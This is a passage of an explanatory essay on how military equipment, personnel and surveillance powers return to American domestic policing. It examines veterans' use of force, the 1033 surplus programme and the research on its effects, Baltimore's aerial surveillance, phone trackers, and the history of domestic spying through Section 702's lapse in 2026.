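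The veterans' experience in uniform probably matters more. Most men who fought the German or Japanese armies had little practice in finding an enemy among civilians. Of the 530 military police units the army activated, 379 never left the United States, and much of their work was riding trains to protect troop movements. Soldiers in Nelson's war often faced the problem that police think they face, an opponent who looks like everyone else. Soldiers in the Philippine war came to face it too.

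Rank matters too. Vollmer, Robinson and Butler ran their forces and could reorganise them as they liked. The veterans of 1946 joined at the bottom, and New York's mayor, William O'Dwyer, warned them that police work would require judgement that orders from a superior could not replace. Nelson was not a chief, but he had the support of a senior officer who could get his idea adopted. A few men with relevant experience and the power to act on it seem to have changed more than tens of thousands of recruits who had neither. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases, most of which historians chose because something used abroad had been brought home.

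### Do veterans use more force?

In *Does military veteran status and deployment history impact officer involved shootings?*, Jennifer Reingle Gonzalez and colleagues compared Dallas police officers who had fired their guns on duty with officers who had not. Veterans who had deployed had nearly three times the odds of having been in a shooting as officers without military service. Veterans who had never deployed had about twice the odds.

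The second figure is a problem for a simple boomerang story, because those veterans had learned nothing in a foreign war. Their higher odds must come from something else, such as military training at home, the kind of person who enlists or the assignments that veterans get in the police. Deployment might explain only the smaller gap between the two groups of veterans. The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, found a similar pattern in Boston's records for 2010 to 2015. There were about 28 complaints of excessive force for every 100 officers with military service, against about 17 for every 100 without. A complaint is not proof of misconduct, and officers on dangerous beats attract more of them. Both comparisons suggest that veterans in these two cities use more force on average, but neither shows that they learned to do so abroad.

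The same caution applies to the claim, made during the American immigration raids of 2025 and 2026, that veterans brought habits from Iraq and Afghanistan into immigration enforcement. The Harvard event on Go's work listed increased violence in these raids among the developments to examine through the history of empire, but an analogy between raids and occupations is not evidence about who the agents are. A large number of veterans in the immigration agencies would also be weak evidence, because federal law has favoured veterans in hiring since 1944 and they are common even in agencies that do not use force. The Dallas and Boston figures make the hypothesis plausible. To support it directly, researchers would have to compare veterans with other agents on the same kinds of raid, under the same orders, and separate veterans who had deployed from those who had not. If all these groups behaved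 alike, their orders would be a better explanation than military experience.

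## Return through equipment: surplus weapons, aircraft and phone trackers

Rifles have serial numbers, so a weapon should be easier to trace from a war to a police station than what a veteran learned. Researchers can show fairly easily that the equipment arrived, but they have had much more trouble working out what difference it made. This is true even of the best-known channel, the 1033 Program, through which the American armed forces give surplus property to the police.

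### Who gets what

Congress first authorised these transfers in 1990, mainly to help with drug enforcement, and made them permanent in 1997. The name comes from section 1033 of that year's defence act. To join, a police department needs permission from a state coordinator and the Pentagon's supply agency. It then requests particular items and explains why it needs them. Wisconsin Emergency Management describes the range on offer as "From paperclips to airplanes". The items are free, but the department pays for shipping and any repairs.

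According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information*, the military has handed over property that originally cost it more than $8.4 billion, including $164 million worth in the 2025 financial year. More than 8,800 agencies have enrolled. Small arms make up less than 2 per cent of the equipment and tactical vehicles less than 1 per cent, but these shares appear to count items, so an armoured truck counts the same as a pair of boots. By value, military vehicles made up 55 per cent of everything transferred by 2014, and weapons and gear such as assault rifles, night-vision goggles and body armour made up another 40 per cent, according to *Police safety, killings by the police* (Masera, 2021).

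A surplus mine-resistant truck counts as a boomerang, unlike a surplus filing cabinet, because the military bought it to survive roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The timing of the transfers also links the programme to those wars. By Masera's count, police received about $130 million worth of military equipment between 1997 and 2009, or roughly $10 million a year. From 2010 to 2014, as American forces withdrew, the average was $226 million a year. Because the programme already existed and transfers jumped when the troops left, this is better evidence than most that a foreign war raises the odds of domestic use, though police demand may have changed too. The transfers also fit Coyne and Hall's cost argument, because police pay only to ship a truck that the army has already bought.

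Police have their own reasons for wanting military equipment. For *Laundering Militarization* (2023), Katzenstein spent time with officers and SWAT teams in Maryland, who mostly saw the equipment as a matter of being prepared. One young officer argued that the public expects police to deal with shootings and terrorist attacks, so it has to give them the tools. In RAND's *An Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Excess Property Program*, departments said they could not otherwise afford some of what they received.

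The Pentagon has not always known who was receiving its equipment. Federal auditors invented a law enforcement agency, gave it a website that cited a nonexistent law, and obtained about 100 controlled items worth $1.2 million, according to Public Spend Forum (2017). The items included night-vision goggles and bomb-disposal robots. Among real agencies, RAND counted 268 suspensions and 24 expulsions from the programme in the financial years 2014 to 2016, most often over missing weapons.

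### Bans, recalls and reversals

In August 2014 an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot dead an unarmed Black teenager, and police met the protests that followed with armoured vehicles and military-grade weapons. President Obama ordered a review, and in January 2015 he issued an executive order that led to a list of banned equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles, armed aircraft, grenade launchers, bayonets and firearms of .50 calibre or more.

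The list was less severe than it looked, because the Defense Logistics Agency had only ever given police three of the banned types. By April 2016 the agency had taken back 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. Police kept their wheeled armoured vehicles, and Katzenstein calls the whole reform symbolic.

President Trump revoked the order in August 2017, and tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again. Congress then wrote a shorter list of bans into the defence act for 2021, covering bayonets, most grenades, weaponised tracked vehicles and weaponised drones. The agency searched for newly illegal items and found 63 bayonets in five departments. President Biden went further in May 2022 with an order that banned silencers and let police have vehicles with no civilian equivalent only for emergencies such as disasters, hostage rescues and terrorist attacks. Police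 returned 240 silencers. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, and in April 2025 told the government to give local police more surplus equipment.

By 2026 the programme was becoming more generous than at any time since Ferguson. *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026), an article in the supply agency's own magazine, reports that police now come ahead of every other outside claimant once the armed forces have declined an item. In March the agency also began to give departments legal ownership of small arms, starting with two held by a Michigan sheriff. Police across the country hold about 40,000 such weapons on loan. The agency presents the change as a way to cut paperwork, but its larger effect could be to make the weapons harder to recall. Obama could recall the bayonets and launchers because they still belonged to the Pentagon. Once a department owns its rifles, a future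 president will probably need the department's consent, or a new law, to get them back.

A bill to restrict the 1033 Program went to the House Armed Services Committee in March 2026 (Law Officer, 2026). But even if Congress abolished the programme, police would have other suppliers. The 1122 Program lets them buy new equipment through federal contracts, and the government publishes no comparable data about it. One campaigner's best guess, quoted in The Intercept (2025), is that these purchases exceed $500 million. The Policing Project's *The 1033 program and Police militarization*, which drew on visits to eight police agencies, found that they got military-style equipment from several sources and preferred the others to surplus.

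### Does the equipment reduce crime?

When the Trump administration lifted the ban in 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions said studies had shown that surplus equipment reduces crime. The American Economic Association noted that the Justice Department was relying on two papers from the same issue of an economics journal.

One of them, *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?* (Bove and Gavrilova, 2017), used records of more than 176,000 transfers between 2006 and 2012. Bove and Gavrilova compared counties that often received equipment with counties that seldom did, in years after high military spending and in years after low spending. Comparing counties only by how much equipment they had could mislead, because places where crime is rising may ask for more. Military spending, however, depends on events such as the war in Afghanistan, not on local crime. If crime falls more in the frequent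 recipients than in the other counties after a high-spending year, the equipment is a plausible reason.

They estimated that 10 per cent more aid prevented 5.9 crimes per 100,000 people, about 0.24 per cent of the average. The effect is tiny, but an extra $5,800 or so per county per year bought a social benefit that they valued at about $112,000. Arrest rates did not change, so they concluded that the equipment deterred criminals rather than helping police to catch more of them. The other paper, *Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues, 2017), reported fewer complaints from citizens, fewer assaults on officers and more drug arrests.

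Both papers compared counties. But departments receive the equipment, and a county can contain many departments. Suppose that one county has a city force and a suburban force, and only the suburb asks for surplus gear (the numbers are invented):

| | Equipment received | Crimes before | Crimes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City police | $0 | 6,000 | 5,400 | −10% |
| Suburban police | $500,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |
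| Whole county | $500,000 | 7,000 | 6,450 | −8% |

Crime rose in the only place that received equipment, and fell in the city for some unrelated reason. But a researcher who sees only the bottom row finds a county that received half a million dollars' worth of equipment and had 8 per cent less crime. One such county would have little effect on a national study, but if urban crime is falling in many counties where the suburbs are acquiring equipment, the programme will appear to reduce crime.

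In *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, Gunderson and colleagues (2021) repeated the earlier analyses department by department, using newer and more detailed audit data, and found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime. They also found that the older data, which the government released in 2014, did not match records from 2018. According to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020), some counties were listed as receiving weapons only in the older records, and others only in the newer ones.

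The Pentagon's database lists what departments hold at a given moment. If a department received ten rifles in 2008 and returned them in 2012, a list from 2014 omits them, and a researcher who uses that list to reconstruct the past will count the department as never having had them. Lowande (2020), in *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, used 3.8 million archived inventory records to see how often this happens. About one weapon in five was returned or destroyed within five years. In a typical three months, more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from the inventories and only about 4,000 were added, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). The losses were also associated with policing outcomes, so researchers cannot treat them as random noise.

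Obama's recall let Lowande estimate the equipment's effects despite the bad records. Several hundred departments had to give up equipment at about the same time, while others kept similar equipment, sometimes for arbitrary reasons. Lowande compared the change in crime between the two groups. For example, if violent crime had risen by 4 per cent where police lost equipment and by 1 per cent where they kept it, the recall would have been responsible for about 3 percentage points of the rise. The actual differences in violent crime and officer safety were negligible or too small to detect.

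This is the best evidence on crime, and it is consistent with *Re-evaluating police militarization* by Mummolo, whose earlier work found no sign that SWAT teams reduced crime or protected officers. But the recall removed bayonets, old grenade launchers and tracked vehicles, and left the rifles, so it was unlikely to affect crimes such as burglary. Lowande claims only that reforms on a similar scale would not bring the dangers that supporters of the programme predict. A recall of all 40,000 small arms might turn out differently.

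### Does it make police more violent?

The claim that military equipment makes police kill more people is less well supported than its popularity suggests, and so is the claim that it doesn't. Bove and Gavrilova reported no effect on the number of suspects killed, and said their figures came from an FBI dataset on officers killed and assaulted. Koslicki and colleagues (2021), in *Fatal outcomes of militarization*, point out that this dataset does not record suspects' deaths, and that Harris and colleagues said they took their figures from Bove and Gavrilova.

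By contrast, Lawson found that police departments killed more civilians as they acquired more surplus equipment. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported a similar pattern in Georgia, where the 7 per cent of agencies that had received surplus military gear over ten years killed 17 per cent of the 261 people whom police fatally shot. The newspaper warned that this did not prove the equipment caused the killings. Big-city departments may be more likely both to ask for equipment and to shoot people.

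Koslicki and colleagues tested something close to that explanation. In the raw data, departments with more valuable equipment killed slightly fewer people. After the researchers removed office goods and irrelevant deaths, this link disappeared, but departments that had received more items killed somewhat more people. That link also disappeared when they split the departments by size. Because the results change so much with how the data are cleaned, they can't support a confident claim in either direction.

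Masera makes the most serious case that surplus equipment causes harm. Police collect the equipment from storage sites at certain military bases, so departments near a site can get it more cheaply. Masera compared these departments with others equally close to a base that had no storage site. The two groups followed similar trends before the withdrawal from Iraq and Afghanistan, but afterwards police killings rose more near the storage sites. Masera estimates that this amounted to 64 extra deaths a year nationally, along with 12,440 more assaults on officers.

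The design deals with the county problem and with departments that arm themselves because crime is rising. It does not fully deal with the inventory problem, because Masera counted everything a department had received as its stock, including items it later returned or destroyed. That error probably matters less for the comparison between near and distant departments than for the figure of 64. Masera's data also end in 2014. The equipment plausibly leads to more deaths, but nobody has settled the question. Lowande is leading a project for the Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention that uses the policy changes under Obama, Trump and Biden to isolate the effect of military weapons on police shootings.

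### The aeroplane over Baltimore

Wide-area cameras give police a new ability, unlike surplus rifles, which add to what they already have. Ross McNutt, an Air Force Academy graduate, invented Angel Fire for the war in Iraq. Its cameras could watch a whole city from a plane. After a bomb went off, analysts could run the images backwards to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. McNutt then founded a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, and looked for customers among American police departments. Because the same inventor took the idea from Iraq to American cities, the link between foreign and domestic use is as strong as it is for Edward Henry's fingerprint files.

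The company's plane flew over Baltimore in 2016 at 4,000 to 10,000 feet and photographed the mostly Black east and west of the city once a second. People appeared only as smudges. An analyst would find the smudge at the scene of a shooting, follow it from frame to frame, and look for a point where it passed a street camera that might show who the person was. Private donors paid for the flights, and Katzenstein writes that the police did not tell the public, the mayor or the city council about them. Journalists revealed the programme that August, and the flights stopped amid the protests that followed.

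The idea survived because the murders continued, having risen from around 200 a year to around 350 after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died in 2015 of injuries he suffered in police custody. A company employee told Katzenstein in 2018 that the company wanted to combine the aerial images with street cameras, gunshot detectors and number-plate readers. In April 2020 the city's spending board approved a six-month trial by three votes to two, and a private foundation again paid for it. From May to October, planes recorded about 90 per cent of the city during daylight. As safeguards, supporters said that images would be stored for no more than 45 days and that nobody would be followed from one day to the next, but according to Katzenstein neither claim turned out to be entirely true.

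A Baltimore activist group, Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, had sued before the trial's first flight. A district judge and a panel of three appeal judges refused to stop the planes, but in June 2021 the full federal appeals court for the region reversed those decisions by eight votes to seven. The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a suspect's phone location records. On this reasoning, people expect passers-by to see them on one street, but they don't expect anyone to be able to reconstruct all their movements afterwards. The Baltimore images made that reconstruction possible even though they showed no faces, because a track that starts at the same house each morning soon identifies whoever lives there. The police had therefore carried out a search without a warrant whenever they consulted the images.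 The dissenters answered that the planes could not follow anyone overnight, and that a city with so many murders should be free to try a limited experiment.

### Phone trackers and Predators

Baltimore's police were also heavy users of cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a mobile phone mast. A phone constantly searches for a strong signal, so it connects to the simulator and transmits the number that identifies its subscriber. Police who know a suspect's number can discard all the others, then measure the signal from several positions to trace the phone to a single flat. The device necessarily collects the numbers of everyone else nearby and can interrupt their calls.

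Harris Corporation, a defence contractor, sold the best-known model, the Stingray, to military and intelligence customers as well as to police. Its foreign origin is less clear than Angel Fire's, though accounts of the boomerang effect often include it. FBI technicians were already using an early phone tracker in North Carolina in 1995 to hunt the hacker Kevin Mitnick. It may be more accurate to describe the Stingray as a product that one manufacturer sold to two markets.

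The FBI made local police sign agreements not to disclose their use of cell-site simulators, and some prosecutors gave up evidence rather than explain how police had found a suspect. In 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that his department had used the devices about 4,300 times since 2007. That September the Justice Department began to require its own agents to get a warrant in most cases. In 2016 a Maryland appeals court ruled that Baltimore police needed one too, in a case where they had hidden the device from the judge who approved their search. Even so, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that the Secret Service and the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement had sometimes used simulators without the required court orders.

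Predator drones came into domestic use when a civilian agency, Customs and Border Protection, bought its own. It has flown them unarmed along the borders since 2005, and they are essentially the same aircraft that the Air Force arms for strikes abroad. In 2011 a North Dakota sheriff borrowed one to check whether members of a farming family who had chased off his deputies with guns were still armed. This is function creep, the gradual use of a system beyond its approved purpose. The agency flew a Predator over Minneapolis in May 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and flew Predators over Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids.

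The armed forces' own drones have played a much smaller part. The Pentagon's inspector general found fewer than 20 domestic missions between 2006 and 2015, all of them lawful. The rules required the defence secretary's approval in most cases. Police have to ask the military to use its drones, and the military is wary of domestic work, but a law enforcement agency that owns a drone can lend it out on request.

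### What held the equipment back

Baltimore's plane had stopped flying before the appeals court ruled. The trial had run out, and a new mayor, who had voted against it as council president, cancelled the contract in February 2021. Publicity had ended the earlier secret flights within weeks in 2016, but it did not prevent an open programme four years later, when frightened residents and politicians could be persuaded to accept one. The court's ruling is harder to undo. It makes it difficult for a later mayor to restart the flights without warrants, and it binds police in the five states that the court covers, but it was decided by a single vote.

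Budgets restrained the police less than Madison hoped they would restrain an army. Surplus rifles cost a town almost nothing, and donors paid for Baltimore's police surveillance flights, so local politicians had no large bill to reject. Since 2016 federal law has required local governing bodies to approve controlled items from the 1033 Program, but the Policing Project describes this as a general annual sign-off and wants officials to review each request. Cost has been a bigger obstacle for Predator drones. In 2014 an inspector general estimated that the border agency's drones cost more than $12,000 per flight hour and advised against spending $443 million on more.

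Mummolo reports a high rate of compliance with the recall of surplus equipment, but the policy did not last because one president can cancel another's order. The ban that Congress wrote into law for 2021 has remained in force through two changes of president, perhaps partly because it covers equipment that police rarely had.

Courts have restricted the use of phone trackers but not banned it, and they acted only after years in which judges did not know what they were authorising. No court has imposed a similar limit on the Predators. Older Supreme Court decisions let police look down from public airspace without a warrant, and watching a crowd for an afternoon is far more limited than recording a city for six months. Public exposure does not seem to deter the officials in charge either. The 2020 flight over Minneapolis came to light only because outsiders tracked the aircraft's signals, but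 in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security itself posted drone footage of the Los Angeles protests.

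## Return through surveillance powers and data

Officials can secretly turn an interception system, such as the cable tap described earlier, on their own country with almost no changes. Much of what Americans know about how often this happened before the 1970s comes from a Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and published its final reports in April 1976.

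### What the Church Committee found

SHAMROCK grew out of wartime censorship. In August 1945 the Army's signals intelligence service asked three cable companies to keep handing over copies of international telegrams, as they had during the war. It wanted the coded messages of foreign governments. The companies feared prosecution, and the defence secretary privately reassured them in 1947. The National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman set up in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, inherited the arrangement. The copies included Americans' telegrams, because the same companies carried them. In the early 1960s the companies began to put telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA's computers pick out any message containing a chosen name. By the early 1970s analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The defence secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, when the committee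 was already asking questions.

The NSA took many of the names from watch lists, a practice it later formalised as MINARET. In the early 1960s these lists were fairly small and covered Americans who had dealings with Cuba or might threaten the president. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing riots and anti-war protests. Other agencies added names too, including those of suspected drug traffickers. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, told the committee that the lists held about 1,650 American names between 1967 and 1973 and led to about 3,900 reports. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on national security grounds, and in October 1973 the attorney general told the NSA to stop. Documents declassified in 2013 show that the lists included Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Frank Church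 himself.

In August 1967 the CIA set up a group, known as CHAOS, to answer the same question for President Johnson, who wanted to know whether foreign powers were directing the anti-war movement. The group was meant to use the agency's overseas sources, but to recognise a foreign contact it had to know who the protesters were, so it opened files on them. Later it trained agents for work abroad by having them join American radical groups, and some of these agents reported on the groups they joined. The CIA accumulated files on about 7,200 Americans and a computer index of some 300,000 names. It repeatedly told the White House it had found no significant foreign control, and each time the White House asked it to look harder. The agency's director closed the programme in March 1974.

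The Army's own files had the most domestic origin. Its intelligence agents already worked in American cities, vetting people for security clearances. After troops went into Detroit during the riot of 1967, commanders wanted warning of the next one. The agents first gathered information on places where trouble might break out, and later on people who attended peaceful meetings. The committee estimated that Army intelligence created files on 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the work in a magazine article in January 1970. Senate hearings followed, and in March 1971 the Pentagon banned most collection of information about civilians who had no connection with the armed forces.

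MINARET is the clearest boomerang of the four, because the NSA used the same staff, computers and intercepted messages for foreign and American names, and had already paid for almost everything it needed. The Army's files are a weaker case, since much of the system that produced them was in the United States from the start. Some of the committee's worst findings involved no foreign capability. In COINTELPRO, a domestic programme that began in 1956, the FBI tried to break up marriages and political groups, and sent King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

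Church gave his best-known warning on the television programme *Meet the Press* on 17 August 1975, while the investigation was still going on. He said that the country needed to monitor messages abroad, but that this capability "could be turned around on the American people" at any time. If a dictator took power, he said, people would have no way to fight back, because the government could find out about any attempt to organise resistance. The committee's evidence supports his claim that the capability could be turned on Americans much better than his claim that it would leave them unable to resist a dictator. Presidents of both parties had received reports on their critics, but Johnson still gave up running for re-election in 1968, and Nixon still resigned in 1974.

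### The walls around domestic spying

When CHAOS began, the law that created the CIA, the National Security Act of 1947, already barred it from exercising police powers or "internal-security functions". In February 1969 the agency's director, Richard Helms, sent the White House a paper on student unrest. His note warned that the section on American students was "not within the charter of this Agency" and that it would be most embarrassing if anyone learned of the paper's existence. He apparently expected no penalty worse than embarrassment, and prosecutors never charged anyone over CHAOS. The ban also had a gap that officials could use in good conscience. The CIA was supposed to study foreign influence, and nobody could rule out foreign influence on Americans without looking at Americans.

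Congress responded to the committee's findings with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, which set up a secret court. Before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, agencies now had to show one of the court's judges probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. Officials who wiretapped people outside these rules could go to prison.

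FISA also required a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to gather foreign intelligence, which courts came to interpret as the *primary* purpose. This limit mattered because FISA orders can run longer than criminal wiretap warrants, and the target of a FISA order usually never finds out. Without the limit, prosecutors could use FISA to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases.

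In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress used the USA PATRIOT Act to loosen the test for surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Gathering foreign intelligence had to be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, rather than "the purpose". Suppose officials want to wiretap an arms dealer with foreign contacts mainly to convict him, but also have a significant interest in learning about the contacts. The surveillance would fail a primary-purpose test but could pass the new one. In 2002 a special appeals court upheld the change, but said the government still could not use FISA solely to prosecute an ordinary crime.

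There was a case for the change. To keep prosecutors from steering intelligence wiretaps, the Justice Department had restricted what intelligence and criminal investigators could tell each other, and FBI staff often thought the restrictions were tighter than they were. The commission that investigated the attacks described how, in August 2001, such confusion kept a criminal investigator out of the search for a future hijacker. But the looser test also made it easier to act on mistakes. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and used FISA to search his home secretly. A district judge later ruled the new test unconstitutional, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because it found that Mayfield, who had settled most of his case, no longer had standing to challenge the law.

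In the same month that Congress loosened the purpose test, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants from the FISA court. The public did not learn of this until December 2005.

Congress had more success, at least on paper, with Total Information Awareness, a research programme that the Pentagon started in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Its purpose was to search travel, financial, medical and other records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. After a public outcry, Congress cut off the programme's money in September 2003. But it kept funding tools for foreign counterterrorism intelligence, as long as agencies used them only overseas or against people who were not American citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the programme's main projects had moved, under new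 names, to a research unit at the NSA's headquarters. By Coyne and Hall's cost argument, continuing to develop these tools for use abroad kept the capability easy to bring back for use at home.

### How Section 702 collects Americans' messages

Section 702 of FISA is the best case for measuring how far a foreign surveillance power reaches into domestic life, because the government publishes yearly figures. The original Act did not cover foreigners abroad, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2023). By 2008 many of them were using American email and internet services, so collecting their messages inside the United States could require an individual court order. Congress created Section 702 that year to remove this requirement. It also gave much of Bush's secret surveillance a legal basis.

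Analysts may target only people who are not "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and some American organisations) and whom they reasonably believe to be outside the country. They must also expect the target to have or communicate foreign intelligence. The FISA court approves the general rules once a year but not the individual targets. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, reported about 349,800 targets in 2025, up from 268,600 in 2023 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). By comparison, the parts of FISA that require an individual order covered 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were US persons.

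Americans' messages enter the system through the people they write to. The NSA may, for example, target a hacker in Minsk who uses an American email service, which must then hand over messages to and from his address. If an accountant in Ohio has written to the hacker, believing him to be a customer, her email goes into the database too. Agencies call this incidental collection. House Intelligence Committee Democrats, who defend Section 702, say this is the only way the agencies obtain information on Americans under the programme, when a foreign target talks to or about them. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans incidental collection affects.

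The FBI receives only part of this material. In 2025 it got data on about 3 per cent of the targets, or roughly 10,600, each relevant to an open national security investigation. An agent can then search the data for a name, phone number or email address. The search collects nothing new, but an agent can use it to find the accountant's stray email and learn about the accountant. Analysts may not target an American under Section 702, but an FBI agent may later search the collected data for an American without a warrant.

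### How often the FBI searched for Americans

The FBI's figures run from December to November, and the table uses the year in which each period ends.

| Year | Unique search terms for US persons | All searches, by the older method |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | 1,324,057 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 3,394,053 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 204,090 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | – |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

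In its report for 2022, the government changed how it counts the FBI's searches for Americans, and it recalculated the figures for the previous two years. The FBI now counts each search term once a year, however often agents use it. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that this hides repeated searches for the same person. The method can also inflate the count, because when agents run many search terms as a batch, the FBI counts every term as American if even one of them is.

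Suppose agents search for one American's email address on five days, another American's name and three phone numbers once each, and a batch of 50 terms, one of which belongs to a third American. That is 59 searches involving three Americans, but the official count is 1 + 4 + 50 = 55. The official figures therefore don't measure the number of searches or the number of people, though they can still show a trend if agents' habits stay roughly the same.

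The 2021 peak is also partly an artefact of one investigation into foreign hackers who had attacked American infrastructure, which accounted for about 1.9 million of that year's searches. Many of the people agents looked up in that investigation were possible victims. The year's other searches probably still numbered around a million.

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 of these searches in violation of the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and members of Congress. The FISA court described the violations as "persistent and widespread". They resemble MINARET but differ in scale and intent. MINARET's names came from deliberate requests by senior officials, whereas many of the FBI's violations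 seem to have come from agents who misunderstood the rules or did not realise what they were searching.

The number of searches fell most steeply after a change in software. Until mid-2021, an agent who searched several FBI databases at once also searched the Section 702 data by default. The FBI then made agents choose to include it, and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more terms. New training followed that winter. Searches fell by 96 per cent in a year, or by almost 90 per cent excluding those from the hacking investigation. Presumably agents had never needed most of those searches, since they stopped making them once the data was no longer included by default.

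In April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act turned many of the FBI's internal rules into law. It required agents to write down their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they searched for an American. It also banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, unless a life was in danger or the government needed the material for a court case. The number of searches for Americans fell by another 90 per cent that year.

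But the count omitted searches made with a filter. The Justice Department learned in August 2024 that FBI staff were using it to pull up the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) describes a drop-down menu from which users could select a case file or an account. The department eventually decided that selecting people in this way amounted to searching for them. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University that wants tighter limits, says the FBI neither counted nor tracked these searches. The FBI disabled the filter only in early 2025, so the totals for both 2024 and 2025 are incomplete, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out. Nobody has published a figure for the missing searches.

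The drop from 2021 is so large that the filter is unlikely to account for all of it, but the filter makes the comparison between 2023 and 2024 much less certain. The official count also rose by 34 per cent in 2025, an increase that ODNI calls slight. The FBI no longer accounts for most of the terms used for Americans. In 2025, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724, about 300 more than the FBI.

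### The argument over a warrant

The government's defenders argue that the law lets it search messages it has already lawfully collected without a further warrant. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to the FBI reading a suspect's tax return that the tax authorities already hold, which requires no warrant. The FISA court has repeatedly agreed that searches of the collected messages need no separate warrant.

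A federal district court in New York disagreed in early 2025, in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident whom agents had arrested in 2011 as he tried to board a flight on his way to Pakistan. It was the first court to rule that searching Section 702 data for an American generally requires a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). An appeals court had already compared these searches to searching a mobile phone, which police can lawfully seize during an arrest but usually need a warrant to look through. The phone is a better comparison than the tax return, because people file tax returns knowing that the government will read them. The judge still let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand, because the agents had reasonably believed that they were following the law. The case is now on its second appeal.

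The practical argument for searching without a warrant is stronger. An agent who receives a tip about a possible attack often searches for an American's name before having any evidence against that person. A judge could not issue a warrant at that stage, and the search might show that the tip was wrong. Searches can also help victims. In 2025, the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person it was looking up, such as someone whose company foreign hackers had attacked.

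Critics can reply that victims could consent to searches, and that a warrant rule could make an exception for emergencies. Another 3,934 search terms in 2025 concerned people whom the FBI was already investigating, and in some of those cases it may have had enough evidence for a warrant. The judge in Hasbajrami's case found that agents had searched over many months and had plenty of time to ask for one. The hardest cases involve Americans whom the FBI has some reason to suspect, but without enough evidence to satisfy a judge. Supporters of a warrant requirement think it should protect these people in particular.

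Officials often point to the value of the programme as a whole. More than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, according to a government figure quoted in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). That is a good argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it is almost irrelevant to searching those messages for Americans, which is what the warrant dispute is about.

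*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports that 98.9 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data complied with the rules. The FBI also reported opening no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans based on that data from 2020 to 2025. If the figures are right, this power has not become a general tool for ordinary policing. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, found real progress, but Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) notes that the inspector general had studied only one year and would not say that the problems were "entirely in the past".

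### How the law lapsed in 2026

The 2024 Act renewed Section 702 for only two years, so Congress had to vote again by 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House of Representatives tried a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one that President Trump had demanded. Both votes failed, and Congress extended the law to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (Peller and Pecorin, 2026). The House had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader had already called "dead on arrival". The Senate rejected the bill, and the two chambers agreed to extend the law for another 45 days instead.

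That extension ran out too. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a federal housing agency, as temporary head of ODNI. Some Democrats who had trusted earlier administrations with the power evidently did not want to give it to this one. A final attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, and Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. It lapsed because lawmakers could not agree on anything before the expiry date they had written into the law. Congress never voted to abolish it or to require a warrant.

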